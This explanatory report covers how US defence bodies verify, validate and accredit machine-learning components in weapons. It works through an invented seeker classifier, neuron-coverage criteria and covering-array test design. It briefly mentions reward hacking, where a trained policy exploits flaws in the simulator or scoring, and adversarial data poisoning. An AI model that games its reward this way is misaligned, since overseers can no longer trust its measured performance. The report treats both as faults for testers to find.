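# Verification, validation and accreditation of machine-learning components in weapons

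## What must be shown about a learned component

The US Department of Defense (DoD) uses verification, validation and accreditation (VV&A) to decide whether it can rely on a model or simulation. It has recently begun to apply VV&A to learned components too, the parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Most are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values (parameters) that a training procedure sets from examples. One network might distinguish armoured vehicles from buses in a missile's seeker, the sensor and processor that find the target. Another might fly an aircraft by turning readings of speed, height and attitude into movements of the control surfaces.

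A military that wants to field either one needs evidence that it meets its specification and that the specification describes what the military needs. Engineers have mature ways of collecting this evidence for ordinary software, but much of that practice assumes that one person wrote the logic and another can read it. Neither is true of a trained network.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

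DoD (2024) defines the three terms in Instruction 5000.61, its department-wide policy on modelling and simulation. Verification checks that a model or simulation matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately the model or simulation represents the real world for one specific intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that the model or simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose.

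To verify a simulation that draws infrared images of trucks, engineers check that the program correctly computes the heat and optics formulas its designers wrote down. To validate it, they compare its images with those a real infrared camera took of real trucks. The simulation could pass the first check and fail the second if, for instance, the formulas were coded perfectly but left out the heat of the engine. Finally, an official accredits the simulation by signing a statement that its images are good enough for a specific use, such as testing one seeker in daylight out to five kilometres. That accreditation would not cover night tests.

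Accreditation is a decision rather than a measurement. DoD wants the record to state who made it, the exact version they accepted, the criteria they applied, and the limitations and risks they knew of. A separate manual, 5000.102 (DoD, 2024), covers simulations that support operational and live-fire tests.

Instruction 5000.61 covers models, simulations and "associated data" but does not mention machine learning. In its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) for government test teams, DoD interprets the instruction as requiring VV&A of the trained model and of the data developers used to build and assess it.

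The fit is a little awkward. In the instruction a "model" is a representation of some system or process. A target classifier doesn't represent anything in that sense; it takes in an image and puts out a label. DoD warns in the guidebook that the two uses of the word differ, and then applies the one policy to both. The result looks like this:

| | Verification | Validation | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|
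| Simulation | It matches its developer's description and specifications | It represents the real world well enough for the intended use | An authority accepts it for a stated purpose |
| Dataset | Labels are correct, the format is usable, there are enough examples, and nobody has tampered with them | It covers the mission and is statistically representative of it; synthetic examples are as good as real ones | An authority accepts it for stated tests or missions |
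| Trained model | It performs its task on data kept out of training | It performs well enough for the real environment and the way forces will use it | An authority accepts it for a stated use |

*Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a briefing on the guidebook from the Institute for Defense Analyses, ties verification, validation and accreditation to the order in which developers prepare data. Verification covers cleaning, transforming and normalising the data. Validation covers sampling it and splitting it into parts, and accreditation applies to the test part, for one particular application. Much of the work in this scheme comes before there is a network to test.

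DoD acknowledged in the guidebook that, as of February 2025, it had issued no official guidance on how to comply with the data requirements. The instruction leaves the details to the individual services and agencies. The terminology can also be confusing, because machine-learning developers use "validation data" to mean the examples that guide and tune a network during training, which is unrelated to validation in the policy sense.

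Developmental testing happens while a system is being built, and shows what the component and the system can do, where they fail and what needs fixing. Operational testing, which DoD Instruction 5000.98 (DoD, 2024) governs, assesses whether the whole system is effective, suitable and survivable when real users operate it under realistic conditions.

For operational tests of AI, DoD Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024) requires testers to keep an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. The dataset must include examples unlike the training data, because good performance on familiar inputs alone is weak evidence that a network works. Weapons that select and engage targets on their own face further reviews under a separate directive. DoD (2025) has also published a companion guidebook on testing autonomous systems.

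### Perception and control

Two kinds of learned component matter most in weapons, and their specifications look quite different.

A perception component, such as a detector or a classifier, turns sensor data into a statement about what is there. Developers usually build one by supervised learning: they supply many examples with the right answer attached, and training adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the answers. Because each example carries its answer, testers can sort every result into one of four bins. A true positive is a target that the network accepts, and a false negative is a target that it misses. A false positive is a non-target that it accepts, and a true negative is a non-target that it rejects. The usual measures are ratios of these counts:

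- probability of detection (also recall) = true positives ÷ all real targets
- false-positive rate = false positives ÷ all real non-targets
- precision = true positives ÷ everything the network accepted

None of these is sufficient alone as a specification. DoD gives the example of a terrorism predictor that always predicts no attack, which would be 99.99999 percent accurate but useless. Its other example is a chemical-agent detector whose contractor is rewarded only for catching attacks. Training then penalizes misses heavily, so false alarms increase and may make the detector unusable on real missions. A workable specification therefore needs at least two limits, one on misses and one on false alarms, chosen by someone who knows the mission.

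A control component chooses a sequence of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Developers often train one by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries a task many times and a reward function scores each attempt. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. There is usually no answer key for individual actions. As DoD explains in the guidebook, evaluators can judge the choices only at the end of the task, by whether the policy reached its goal, and the success rate is the only generic performance measure for such policies.

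A success rate leaves out most of what a flight engineer would want to know. A fuller specification describes the behaviour of the closed loop, which is the controller together with the aircraft and the air it moves through. For example, it might require the controller to hold a commanded altitude to within 15 metres, never exceed 7 g, and never descend below 150 metres, from any starting speed and height in a stated range. Test flights can measure how well the controller holds altitude, but no number of successful flights can prove that it will never break the other two limits.

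The reward function needs checking too. A policy can collect high rewards in training by exploiting a flaw in the simulator or the scoring, and then do badly in the air. DoD calls this reward hacking, and the guidebook assigns developmental testers to find it.

Official procedures are much less detailed for learned control than for learned perception. DoD excludes reinforcement learning from Manual 5000.101 until test procedures for it mature, and describes supervised learning as the most mature area. A programme with a learned flight controller therefore has to develop more of its own methods for showing that the controller is fit for use.

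Either kind of specification also needs an operating envelope, the stated range of conditions in which the component must work. Civil standards call this the operational design domain. An aircraft's envelope might consist of ranges of altitude and speed, along with the permissible weather. The envelope for a perception component has to describe scenes, which is harder to do in a few numbers.

### An invented seeker classifier

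The following example and its numbers are invented. A missile's seeker uses a neural network to accept or reject a vehicle as a target based on an image. The specification requires the network to accept valid vehicle types at least 90% of the time and non-targets at most 1% of the time.

The operating envelope has six factors, meaning conditions that a test can vary, and each factor takes a few values, or levels:

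| Factor | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle type | tank, infantry fighting vehicle, self-propelled gun, missile launcher | 4 |
| Aspect | front, rear, left side, right side | 4 |
| Range | short, medium, long | 3 |
| Weather | clear, rain, fog | 3 |
| Background | open ground, woodland, town | 3 |
| Camouflage | none, netting | 2 |

Multiplying the levels gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 864 combinations. All four vehicle types are valid targets, so to check the 1% limit, testers would replace them with buses, tractors and civilian lorries and vary the other five factors as before.

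Both limits are necessary because each is trivial to meet alone. A classifier can detect every target by accepting everything, or avoid ever accepting a bus by rejecting everything. Between these extremes, developers can usually raise the detection rate by making the network accept objects more readily, but this also increases false positives.

A classifier can meet both limits and still be wrong about most of the objects it accepts on a mission. Suppose that one in a hundred of the objects the seeker examines is a valid target. Among 10,000 objects, a classifier exactly at its limits then accepts 90 of the 100 targets and 99 of the 9,900 non-targets, so more than half of what it accepts (99 out of 189) is not a valid target. If half the objects were targets, the share of wrong acceptances would be about 1%. Verification can establish the 90% and the 1%, but validation must determine whether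 those are the right numbers for what the missile will fly over. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the general point that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance (CNAS, 2025).

An average can also hide conditions in which the classifier always fails. Suppose the seeker meets all 864 combinations equally often. It detects 96% of vehicles in 816 of them, but none in the 48 that combine netting, long range and fog (four vehicle types × four aspects × three backgrounds). Average detection is 0.96 × 816 ÷ 864, or about 90.7%. The classifier passes, but an enemy who learns of the failure can use those conditions to avoid detection.

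### Why ordinary software assurance does not carry over

With hand-written software, an engineer can trace a requirement to a part of the design, then to particular lines of code, and write tests that exercise those lines. When a test fails, the engineer can follow the same links back to the fault. DoD treats older, rule-based AI the same way. According to the guidebook, it is "just software" and standard methods apply.

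DoD takes a different view of machine learning and lists five reasons why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many components. Outputs are hard to predict in practice, and small changes in the input can have large effects. Some models are complex and opaque, with very high-dimensional parameter spaces and outputs that depend on the training data in complicated ways. Development teams also change their configurations quickly, so the component under test keeps changing.

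Tracing is the first difficulty, because a requirement such as "detect 90% of valid vehicles" doesn't correspond to any particular part of the seeker's program. A reviewer can check that the code multiplies and adds correctly, but no line of it concerns tanks. The information that distinguishes a tank from a bus is spread across the parameters. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them, and in general none has a plain meaning that a reviewer could compare with a requirement. DoD still asks for traceability, but in a weaker sense, and recommends data cards and model cards for it. These short documents record where the data came from, how developers prepared it, what the model is for and what its known weaknesses are. They help a reviewer reconstruct how the network was developed, but don't identify which parameter to fix.

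Since the logic comes from the data, faults in the data become faults in the weapon. If every training picture of a missile launcher showed snow, the network might learn to recognise snow instead of the launcher. DoD's list of faults includes wrong labels, missing cases, deliberate poisoning by an adversary, and classes that appear too often. The last is nicknamed "giraffing", because a network trained on too many pictures of giraffes reports giraffes in pictures that contain none.

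A test set that closely resembles the training set gives little evidence of how the network will perform in unfamiliar conditions, while one that is too different may make the network fail without informing the evaluation. DoD describes ways of measuring this similarity as current research topics. Evidence about one version of a network also doesn't automatically apply to the next because, as DoD notes in Manual 5000.101, training involves chance and the same data can yield different networks on different runs.

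Sensitivity to small changes undermines testers' ability to generalise from a few trials. Testers measure an aircraft's performance at selected speeds and heights and estimate the rest, which works because physical behaviour mostly changes smoothly and engineers know where it doesn't. An aircraft's performance can change abruptly near the speed of sound, for example, and DoD gives the further example of two-way voice links, which degrade sharply as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. For most machine learning, no theory predicts where such abrupt changes will occur, and regions of bad performance can be scattered through the middle of the operating envelope as well as at its edge. If a seeker recognises a tank at short range and at long range, it probably recognises it at medium range too, but testers can't safely assume so.

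Repeating a trial may not give the same result, because testers cannot reproduce a scene exactly. A second pass over the same tank gives a slightly different image, and the component may give a different answer. DoD concludes that testers should characterise average and worst-case performance separately, perhaps by different methods.

In ordinary software too, a single "if" statement can reverse an output when one number changes by the smallest possible amount, and nobody tests large programs exhaustively. DoD says only that machine-learning models can be more sensitive than traditional software. The sharper difference is that engineers can find an "if" statement, read it, and test both sides of it, but they have no readable list of the places where a network's answer flips. Opacity is therefore a more basic problem than sensitivity, because engineers could test for a sensitivity they could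 locate.

Finally, a test needs a right answer to compare the component's output with, and there may not be one. When testers park a tank on a range, they know what the seeker ought to report. With images from real operations, someone has to label the vehicles afterwards, and that person, like the network, may be unable to identify a vehicle that appears as a few grey pixels in fog. For a learned flight controller, there is often no single correct movement of the controls at a given instant.

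DoD suggests two partial remedies in the guidebook. Metamorphic testing checks whether answers relate to one another as they should. For example, a seeker that accepts a picture of a tank should also accept its mirror image. Differential testing gives the same input to several similar implementations, and disagreement among them suggests a fault. Both methods can expose errors without labels, so many tests can be run with little effort, but neither can establish that an answer is correct. A seeker that mistakes a bus for a tank passes the metamorphic test if it makes the same mistake with the mirror image, and several networks trained on the same flawed data may all make the same mistake and so pass the differential test.

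## Coverage of the network's internal states

Ordinary software also has far too many possible inputs to test them all, so engineers need some way to tell whether their tests have reached the whole program. Civil aviation uses structural coverage, which is a count of the parts of the program that ran during testing. DO-178C, the standard that civil authorities accept for airborne software, demands more coverage as the consequences of a failure get worse:

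- Statement coverage: every statement runs at least once.
- Decision coverage (close to what programmers call branch coverage): every decision, such as an "if", comes out both true and false.
- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC): in addition, each condition within a decision changes the outcome on its own.

Suppose a program releases a weapon only if the weapon is armed, the target is valid and the release zone is clear. One test makes all three conditions true, and the weapon releases. Three more tests each make a different condition false, and the weapon does not release. These four tests achieve MC/DC, whereas testing every combination would take eight.

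Engineers write tests for conventional software from its requirements, then measure which lines of code the tests run. If a line never runs, usually a test or a requirement is missing, or the line has no purpose. An engineer can find out which and fix it.

Code coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, doesn't show how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. A network consists of layers of neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through an activation function. The most common activation function, ReLU, outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The program is essentially a loop that repeats these steps for every neuron, whatever the image. The only branch in the code is inside ReLU, and a single image normally runs both sides of it, because some totals are positive and others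 negative. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found in *DeepXplore* that one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code of most networks they tried.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a chosen threshold t on at least one test. For a set of tests T and a set of neurons N,

NC(T) = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T}| ÷ |N|

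where the bars mean "the number of". Take an invented layer of four neurons in the seeker's classifier, and three test images:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tank, clear weather | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B: tank, rain | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| C: launcher, netting, long range, fog | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0 |

With t = 0.5, images A and C cover neuron 1, and image B covers neurons 1 and 2. Together they cover two of the four neurons, so coverage is 50%. With t = 0.75, only neuron 1 is covered and coverage is 25%. With t = 0, coverage is 75%.

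The calculation does not use the correct answers, so the score is the same whether the network accepts all three vehicles or none. At t = 0.5, image C adds nothing to the score, so a tester who kept only the images that raise coverage would discard it. Yet image C shows the combination of netting, long range and fog in which the invented classifier always fails.

One argument for neuron coverage is that it responds to what an image shows. Pei and colleagues ran pairs of handwritten digits through a network of 268 neurons, about 84 of which were active for each image. Pairs showing the same digit shared an average of 74 active neurons, and pairs showing different digits shared 46.

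### Finer measures

A single threshold discards most of the information in a neuron's output. DeepGauge, a 2018 set of criteria that Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, starts from the lowest and highest output each neuron gave on the training data. k-multisection coverage divides that range into k equal sections:

KMNC(T) = (sections that at least one test reaches, summed over all neurons) ÷ (k × |N|)

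If every neuron in the example ranged from 0 to 1 in training and k = 5, there would be 20 sections. The images reach two sections each for neurons 1, 2 and 3 and one for neuron 4, so the score is 7 ÷ 20, or 35%. Image C again adds nothing. Boundary coverage looks outside the training range instead:

NBC(T) = (neurons that some test pushes above their range + neurons that some test pushes below it) ÷ (2 × |N|)

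Here it is zero.

Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted MC/DC. Three of the six authors worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the British defence ministry's research arm. They treat neurons in one layer as conditions and neurons in the next layer as decisions. In its simplest form, their sign-sign criterion takes a neuron a in layer k and a neuron b in layer k + 1. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ cover the pair (a, b) if

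- sign(a, x₁) ≠ sign(a, x₂),
- sign(b, x₁) ≠ sign(b, x₂), and
- no other neuron in layer k changes sign.

A neuron's sign is positive when the neuron is active. Coverage is the proportion of pairs that are covered. The other three criteria (value-sign, sign-value and value-value) replace one or both changes of sign with a sufficiently large change of value. Two neighbouring layers with 1,000 neurons each already have a million pairs to cover.

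Surprise adequacy, which Jinhan Kim, Robert Feldt and Shin Yoo introduced in 2019, measures how unlike the training data an input looks from inside the network. Let α(x) be the list of neuron outputs that input x produces in a chosen layer. The distance-based version is

DSA(x) = ‖α(x) − α(x_a)‖ ÷ ‖α(x_a) − α(x_b)‖

where x_a is the nearest training example of the class the network assigned to x, and x_b is the nearest training example to x_a from any other class. If the first distance is 6 and the second is 4, the surprise is 1.5: the input lies further from its supposed class than that class lies from its neighbour. Other versions use a probability density or a distance that allows for correlation between neurons. Surprise coverage cuts the range from zero to a chosen maximum into equal buckets and reports the fraction of buckets that contain at least one test.

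### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Pei and colleagues built neuron coverage into DeepXplore, a tool that alters images step by step to make similar networks disagree and to activate neurons no test has yet activated. The tool found thousands of disagreements across 15 networks. To isolate the effect of coverage, Pei and colleagues ran it three times on 2,000 handwritten digits, each time with and without the coverage goal. In the first run, the coverage goal raised the average difference between altered and original images from 237.9 to 283.3, but the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776. Pei and colleagues interpret this as more variety and less repetition. That may be right, but larger pixel differences don't establish that the underlying faults differ.

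Developers of later criteria often relied on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. When adding these to a test set raised the coverage score, they took the rise as a sign that the score tracks faults. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, objected that adversarial examples lie almost everywhere in the finely divided space these criteria define, while natural images are very sparse there. A search designed to fool the network will therefore find failures whether or not it tries to increase coverage. Their short, preliminary paper also included a check on natural inputs, which, according to Guo and colleagues, found no significant correlation between coverage and the misclassification rate.

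A year later, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) reported the largest early experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They tested six image classifiers and two networks that steer cars. To two standard adversarial attacks they added a term that rewards more evenly spread neuron activity, and they varied its weight from 0 to 100,000. This produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. For each combination of network, attack and one of four thresholds, they correlated neuron coverage with the share of images on which the attack succeeded, their measure of defects found.

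Only 2 of the 64 combinations showed a strong positive correlation (0.7 or more), while 33 were negative and 8 could not be computed. Both strong correlations came from one ten-layer network under one attack, and a similar five-layer network gave weakly negative correlations under the same conditions. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. In one case, raising coverage by about 40% led the network to classify 45% of the images as the digit 8, although the set contained equal numbers of all ten digits.

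Part of the negative result may come from the experiment's design. The attack and the coverage term compete within one optimisation, so giving more weight to coverage weakens the attack. Average attack success fell from 65% with no weight on coverage to 35% with the greatest weight. The experiment is good evidence against generating tests by maximising neuron coverage, but weaker evidence about using coverage to measure tests chosen for other reasons. Harel-Canada and colleagues claim only a lack of correlation and don't call the measure useless.

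Adding tests never lowers neuron coverage and tends to reveal more failures, so the two can rise together simply because the test set is larger. Yan et al. (2020) avoided this problem by keeping the number of tests constant and varying the share of adversarial examples. According to Guo and colleagues, surprise coverage rose with the share of failures, while the criteria based on individual neuron outputs did not. Those criteria did respond to the number of different classes in the test set, which had little effect on surprise coverage. Yan et al. concluded that the two types of measure complement each other.

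Surprise adequacy has a mixed record, though. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Wang and colleagues in which it indicated natural errors better than neuron-based criteria did. They also describe a 2020 study in which Jahangirova and Tonella compared neuron coverage and surprise adequacy with mutation testing, in which testers deliberately damage a network and check whether the tests detect the damage. Mutation testing was more sensitive to errors than either measure.

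Coverage has been no better as an indicator of a network's quality. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found only a weak correlation between coverage and numerical estimates of robustness (how well a network's answers hold up under small changes to the input). A later replication by Yang and colleagues with more datasets and network types, also summarised by Guo and colleagues, found that quality did not improve as coverage increased. Ordinary adversarial attacks also found more errors than coverage-guided generation.

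### Layer-wise and distribution-aware criteria

Some researchers concluded that the early criteria were measuring the wrong thing. A network's neurons work together, and counting them one at a time loses the pattern. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues proposed NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which uses the covariance of neuron outputs, a measure of how far each output spreads and how pairs of outputs vary together. For a layer l with m neurons,

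NLC_l = (1 ÷ m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|

and the network's score is the sum over its layers. There is no threshold to choose, and in Yuan and colleagues' experiments NLC outperformed the older criteria.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, doubt that the variance-based measure proposed by Yuan and colleagues is a coverage criterion at all. In their simplest example, two tests that make a single neuron output +10 and −10 give a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the score falls even though more testing has been done. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The final score is 62.5 if the ±5 tests come first, because they are kept, and 100 if the ±10 tests come first. On real networks,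 Kim and colleagues found that the order alone could reduce the score by up to 10.42%.

The critics also dispute the evidence for NLC, because Yuan and colleagues assumed that the more diverse of two test sets should score higher and then judged each criterion by whether it ranked the sets that way. Two of the critics, Kim and Yoo, had introduced a rival criterion, surprise adequacy, so they have a stake in the dispute, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

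In July 2025 Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing and 19 empirical studies of how well it works. They concluded that structural coverage correlates weakly with robustness and that raising coverage does not necessarily find more errors. They also found that the effect of coverage on test generation had not been studied enough. Most of the work uses a few public image collections and older networks, and 50 of the studies used LeNet, a family of small networks for reading digits. It is not known how well these results would transfer to an infrared seeker.

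There is much less evidence for learned controllers. Guo and colleagues describe criteria that count how many neurons stay active for a given time, which suits a flight controller better than counting those active at a single instant. They also cite a reinforcement learning study in which higher coverage was associated with lower rewards. Coverage might therefore help find situations a policy handles badly, but this study is weak evidence for a general claim.

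### A guide for generating tests, or a stopping rule

A weapons programme might write "90% neuron coverage" into its acceptance criteria and stop testing once it reaches that figure. Neuron coverage correlates only weakly with faults, but that is perhaps not the decisive objection. As Harel-Canada and colleagues point out, code coverage may not correlate with defect detection either, and aviation still requires it. A stronger objection may be that an inactive neuron doesn't give an engineer something specific to investigate, as each gap in code coverage does in aviation. The neuron corresponds to no requirement, and nobody can readily say which vehicle or weather would activate it, or whether any real scene would.

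The coverage figure is also arbitrary. On unaltered images, one network tested by Harel-Canada and colleagues had 96% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 and 0.16% at 0.75. NLC has no maximum, so it gives no natural point at which to stop testing. A contractor could also meet a neuron-coverage target with very little computation. Pei and colleagues reached 100% on each of three large image networks in about 45 seconds on a laptop, starting from 35 images, after excluding the layers whose neurons were hardest to activate.

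Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, accepts that structural tests can give hints of systematic errors but says they don't address proof of validity. He argues that such proof requires tests that contain conditions in the proportions the system will meet in use. Testers can also measure coverage of those conditions directly, without looking inside the network.

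There is a better case for using coverage to choose which images to label. Images cost much less to record than to label, so a team with 100,000 unlabelled seeker images could have analysts label the most surprising ones first. The team should compare this with choosing the images on which the network is least confident. Guo and colleagues summarise one study in which a confidence-based method did better overall than coverage, and another in which distance-based surprise coverage did better than both confidence-based and neuron-based measures.

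Somebody must look at any images that a tool generates. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that DeepXplore and a similar tool had turned many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the right answer.

Coverage can guide testing well when the units it counts have a clear meaning. In *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026) applied it to software that looks up passages in a document collection before a language model answers. They counted the passages that at least one test query retrieved, and wrote new queries for the rest. Their method improved a standard score for finding faults early by 10% to 25% over random selection. A tester can read an unretrieved passage and write a question about it, which is not possible with an inactive neuron.

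Tests chosen because they produce unusual internal states are not a representative sample, so their failure rate doesn't estimate the failure rate on a mission. If analysts label the 200 most surprising seeker images and the classifier misses the target in 60 of them, the 70% detection rate does not show that the classifier fails its 90% requirement. The 60 misses are still useful evidence because developers can reproduce and investigate each one, and the accrediting official can weigh it as a known limitation.

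## Choosing test conditions with designed experiments and combinatorial arrays

Testers can also choose tests based on conditions outside the network instead of states inside it. If nobody has tried the seeker on a missile launcher under netting in fog, the team can put a net over a launcher and wait for fog. But the hypothetical seeker has 864 such conditions, and testing each one on a range requires a real vehicle, an aircraft to carry the seeker and the right weather.

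Test teams have two established ways to choose a smaller set of test conditions. A designed experiment estimates how performance depends on the conditions, such as how much fog lowers the detection rate. A combinatorial array ensures that combinations of conditions occur at least once, so the tests can expose a failure that only one combination causes. *Combinatorial Testing for Software Used in Metrology* (Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues, 2012) traces designed experiments to farming research in the 1920s and describes combinatorial testing as an adaptation of them for software. Much of the work on combinatorial testing comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which employs Kacker and Kuhn.

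### Estimating how conditions affect detection

A factorial design varies all the factors together, and a full factorial tries every combination. Running each of the 864 combinations once gives 288 trials in fog, and the same 864 trials include 432 with netting and 216 of each vehicle type. Every trial contributes to the estimate for every factor, so the team learns much more than it would from separate experiments of the same total size. The team could study fog separately by flying the seeker past one tank on open ground, first in clear weather and then in fog, but the result would apply only to that tank in that place.

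The average change that a factor causes is its main effect. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. The flawed classifier described earlier detects 96% of vehicles everywhere except under netting at long range in fog, where it detects none. Its averages over the full factorial would be:

| Conditions | Average detection |
|---|---|
| All 864 combinations | 90.7% |
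| Netting | 85.3% |
| Fog | 80% |
| Long range | 80% |
| Netting and fog | 64% |
| Netting and long range | 64% |
| Fog and long range | 48% |
| Netting, fog and long range | 0% |

An analyst who looked at each factor separately would see three moderate weaknesses. Adding up the three main effects gives a predicted detection rate of 64% for netted vehicles at long range in fog. Including the interactions between pairs of factors lowers the prediction to 21%, and only a model that also includes the three-way interaction gives the true rate of zero.

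Adding percentages can also produce impossible predictions, above 100% or below zero. Analysts therefore usually fit a logistic model, which adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds. With two factors and a detection probability p,

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × fog + b₂ × netting + b₃ × fog × netting

where fog and netting equal 1 when present and 0 otherwise, and b₃ measures the interaction. Suppose b₀ is 3.18, which corresponds to 96% detection, b₁ is −1.2 and b₂ is −1.0. Detection is then 88% in fog alone and 90% with netting alone. Both together give 73% if there is no interaction, and about 27% if b₃ is −2. A condition in which the classifier never succeeds is awkward for this model, because no finite coefficient gives a probability of exactly zero. Standard software then reports an enormous coefficient with a useless margin of error, and the analyst needs a modified fitting method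 or should simply report that condition separately.

A fractional factorial design tests only some of the possible combinations of conditions. With three factors at two levels each (netting or none, fog or clear, long range or short), statisticians commonly split the eight combinations into two halves, one with an odd number of adverse conditions and the other with an even number. A classifier that fails only when netting, fog and long range occur together would fail one of the four runs in the odd half, but three separate main effects would explain those four results equally well. The even half omits the failing combination. Fractional designs like these work well when high-order interactions are small, as they often are in physical systems, but testers cannot assume this about a neural network.

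For an optimal design, the team chooses a model and a computer picks the trials that estimate its coefficients most precisely. This helps when some combinations are impossible or when the number of trials the team can run doesn't fit a standard design. For the seeker, a model with only main effects has 14 coefficients. Adding all two-way interactions brings the total to 83, and adding all three-way interactions brings it to 274. The design needs at least as many different combinations as there are coefficients. The trials are optimal only for the chosen model. With a logistic model, the best trials also depend on the detection probabilities the team is trying to estimate, so the team must start from a guess.

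Space-filling designs suit continuous factors and simulations. In a 50-run Latin hypercube, one such design, the team divides the range of each factor (distance, visibility, the sun's height) into 50 equal slices and uses each slice exactly once. The team chooses all the runs in advance, whereas adaptive search uses earlier results to choose the next run.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference that really exists. Suppose the true detection rate is 90% in clear weather and 80% in fog. The team wants an 80% chance of noticing the difference, and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. A standard approximation gives the number of trials for each weather setting:

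n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20)]² ÷ (0.90 − 0.80)² ≈ 199

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The 0.85 is the average of the two rates. The two settings together need 398 trials. Detecting a drop to 50% would take only 20 trials per setting, while detecting a drop to 85% would take 686.

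Running 199 trials in each of the 864 combinations would take 171,936 trials. The factorial design avoids this, because one trial of each combination already gives at least 216 trials for every level of every factor. Detecting an interaction of 10 percentage points between two two-level factors takes roughly 1,600 trials, about four times as many as detecting a main effect of that size. These calculations only measure whether the team could detect a difference. To show that the classifier meets its 90% requirement, the team needs a statistical acceptance test.

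The formula also assumes independent trials. Testers can't change the weather between passes, so they tend to do all the fog trials on one or two foggy days, often with the same few vehicles. If the passes come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the test needs about 378 trials instead of 199. Good test plans state which factors are hard to change and account for the resulting groups in the analysis.

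### Making sure that combinations occur

A set of tests has full t-way coverage if, for any t factors, every combination of their levels appears in at least one test. A table of tests with this property is a covering array of strength t, and pairwise testing is the case where t = 2.

The seeker's six factors have 149 pairs of values. Vehicle type and aspect alone have 4 × 4 = 16, so no pairwise array can have fewer than 16 tests. The following array achieves that minimum:

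| Test | Vehicle | Aspect | Range | Weather | Background | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tank | front | short | fog | open | netting |
| 2 | tank | rear | long | rain | open | netting |
| 3 | tank | left | short | clear | woodland | none |
| 4 | tank | right | medium | clear | town | none |
| 5 | infantry vehicle | front | long | clear | woodland | none |
| 6 | infantry vehicle | rear | short | clear | town | netting |
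| 7 | infantry vehicle | left | medium | rain | open | netting |
| 8 | infantry vehicle | right | short | fog | open | none |
| 9 | gun | front | short | rain | town | none |
| 10 | gun | rear | medium | fog | woodland | none |
| 11 | gun | left | short | clear | open | netting |
| 12 | gun | right | long | clear | open | netting |
| 13 | launcher | front | medium | clear | open | netting |
| 14 | launcher | rear | short | clear | open | none |
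| 15 | launcher | left | long | fog | town | none |
| 16 | launcher | right | short | rain | woodland | netting |

Fog and netting occur together in test 1, fog and long range in test 15, and netting and long range in tests 2 and 12. No test has all three, so the tests never include the combination that the flawed classifier always fails on, and the classifier has about an even chance of detecting all 16 vehicles.

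There are 617 triples of values, and covering them takes at least 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 tests. Any array that covers them all includes a test with netting, long range and fog together. A single miss in that test might not stand out, because a classifier with 96% detection would also miss about two of the other vehicles by chance. The team should therefore repeat every condition that produced a miss. If the detection rate in a condition were really 96%, three further misses in a row would happen about once in 16,000 attempts. Testers of ordinary software rarely need this step, since the same input usually gives the same failure.

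Designed experiments often use orthogonal arrays, in which every pair of settings appears equally often. A covering array only has to include each pair at least once, so it is smaller but less suitable for estimating effects. The array above, for example, has eight tests in clear weather and only four in fog.

*Combinatorial Testing* (Bryce, Lei and colleagues, 2010) describes a common way to build covering arrays. The algorithm begins with every combination of the first t factors and then adds the remaining factors one at a time. For each new factor, it gives each existing test in turn the level that covers the most missing combinations, then adds tests for any still missing. ACTS, a free NIST tool, uses this approach, and according to Kacker and colleagues it can also leave out impossible combinations.

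NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* gives the number of tests needed to cover all t-way combinations as roughly proportional to vᵗ × log n, for n factors with v levels each. The number of tests therefore grows slowly as factors are added, but exponentially as t, the strength of the array, increases. Twenty factors with five levels each have about 95 trillion combinations, but Bryce and colleagues report that as few as 45 tests can cover all the pairs.

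### Evidence from software faults

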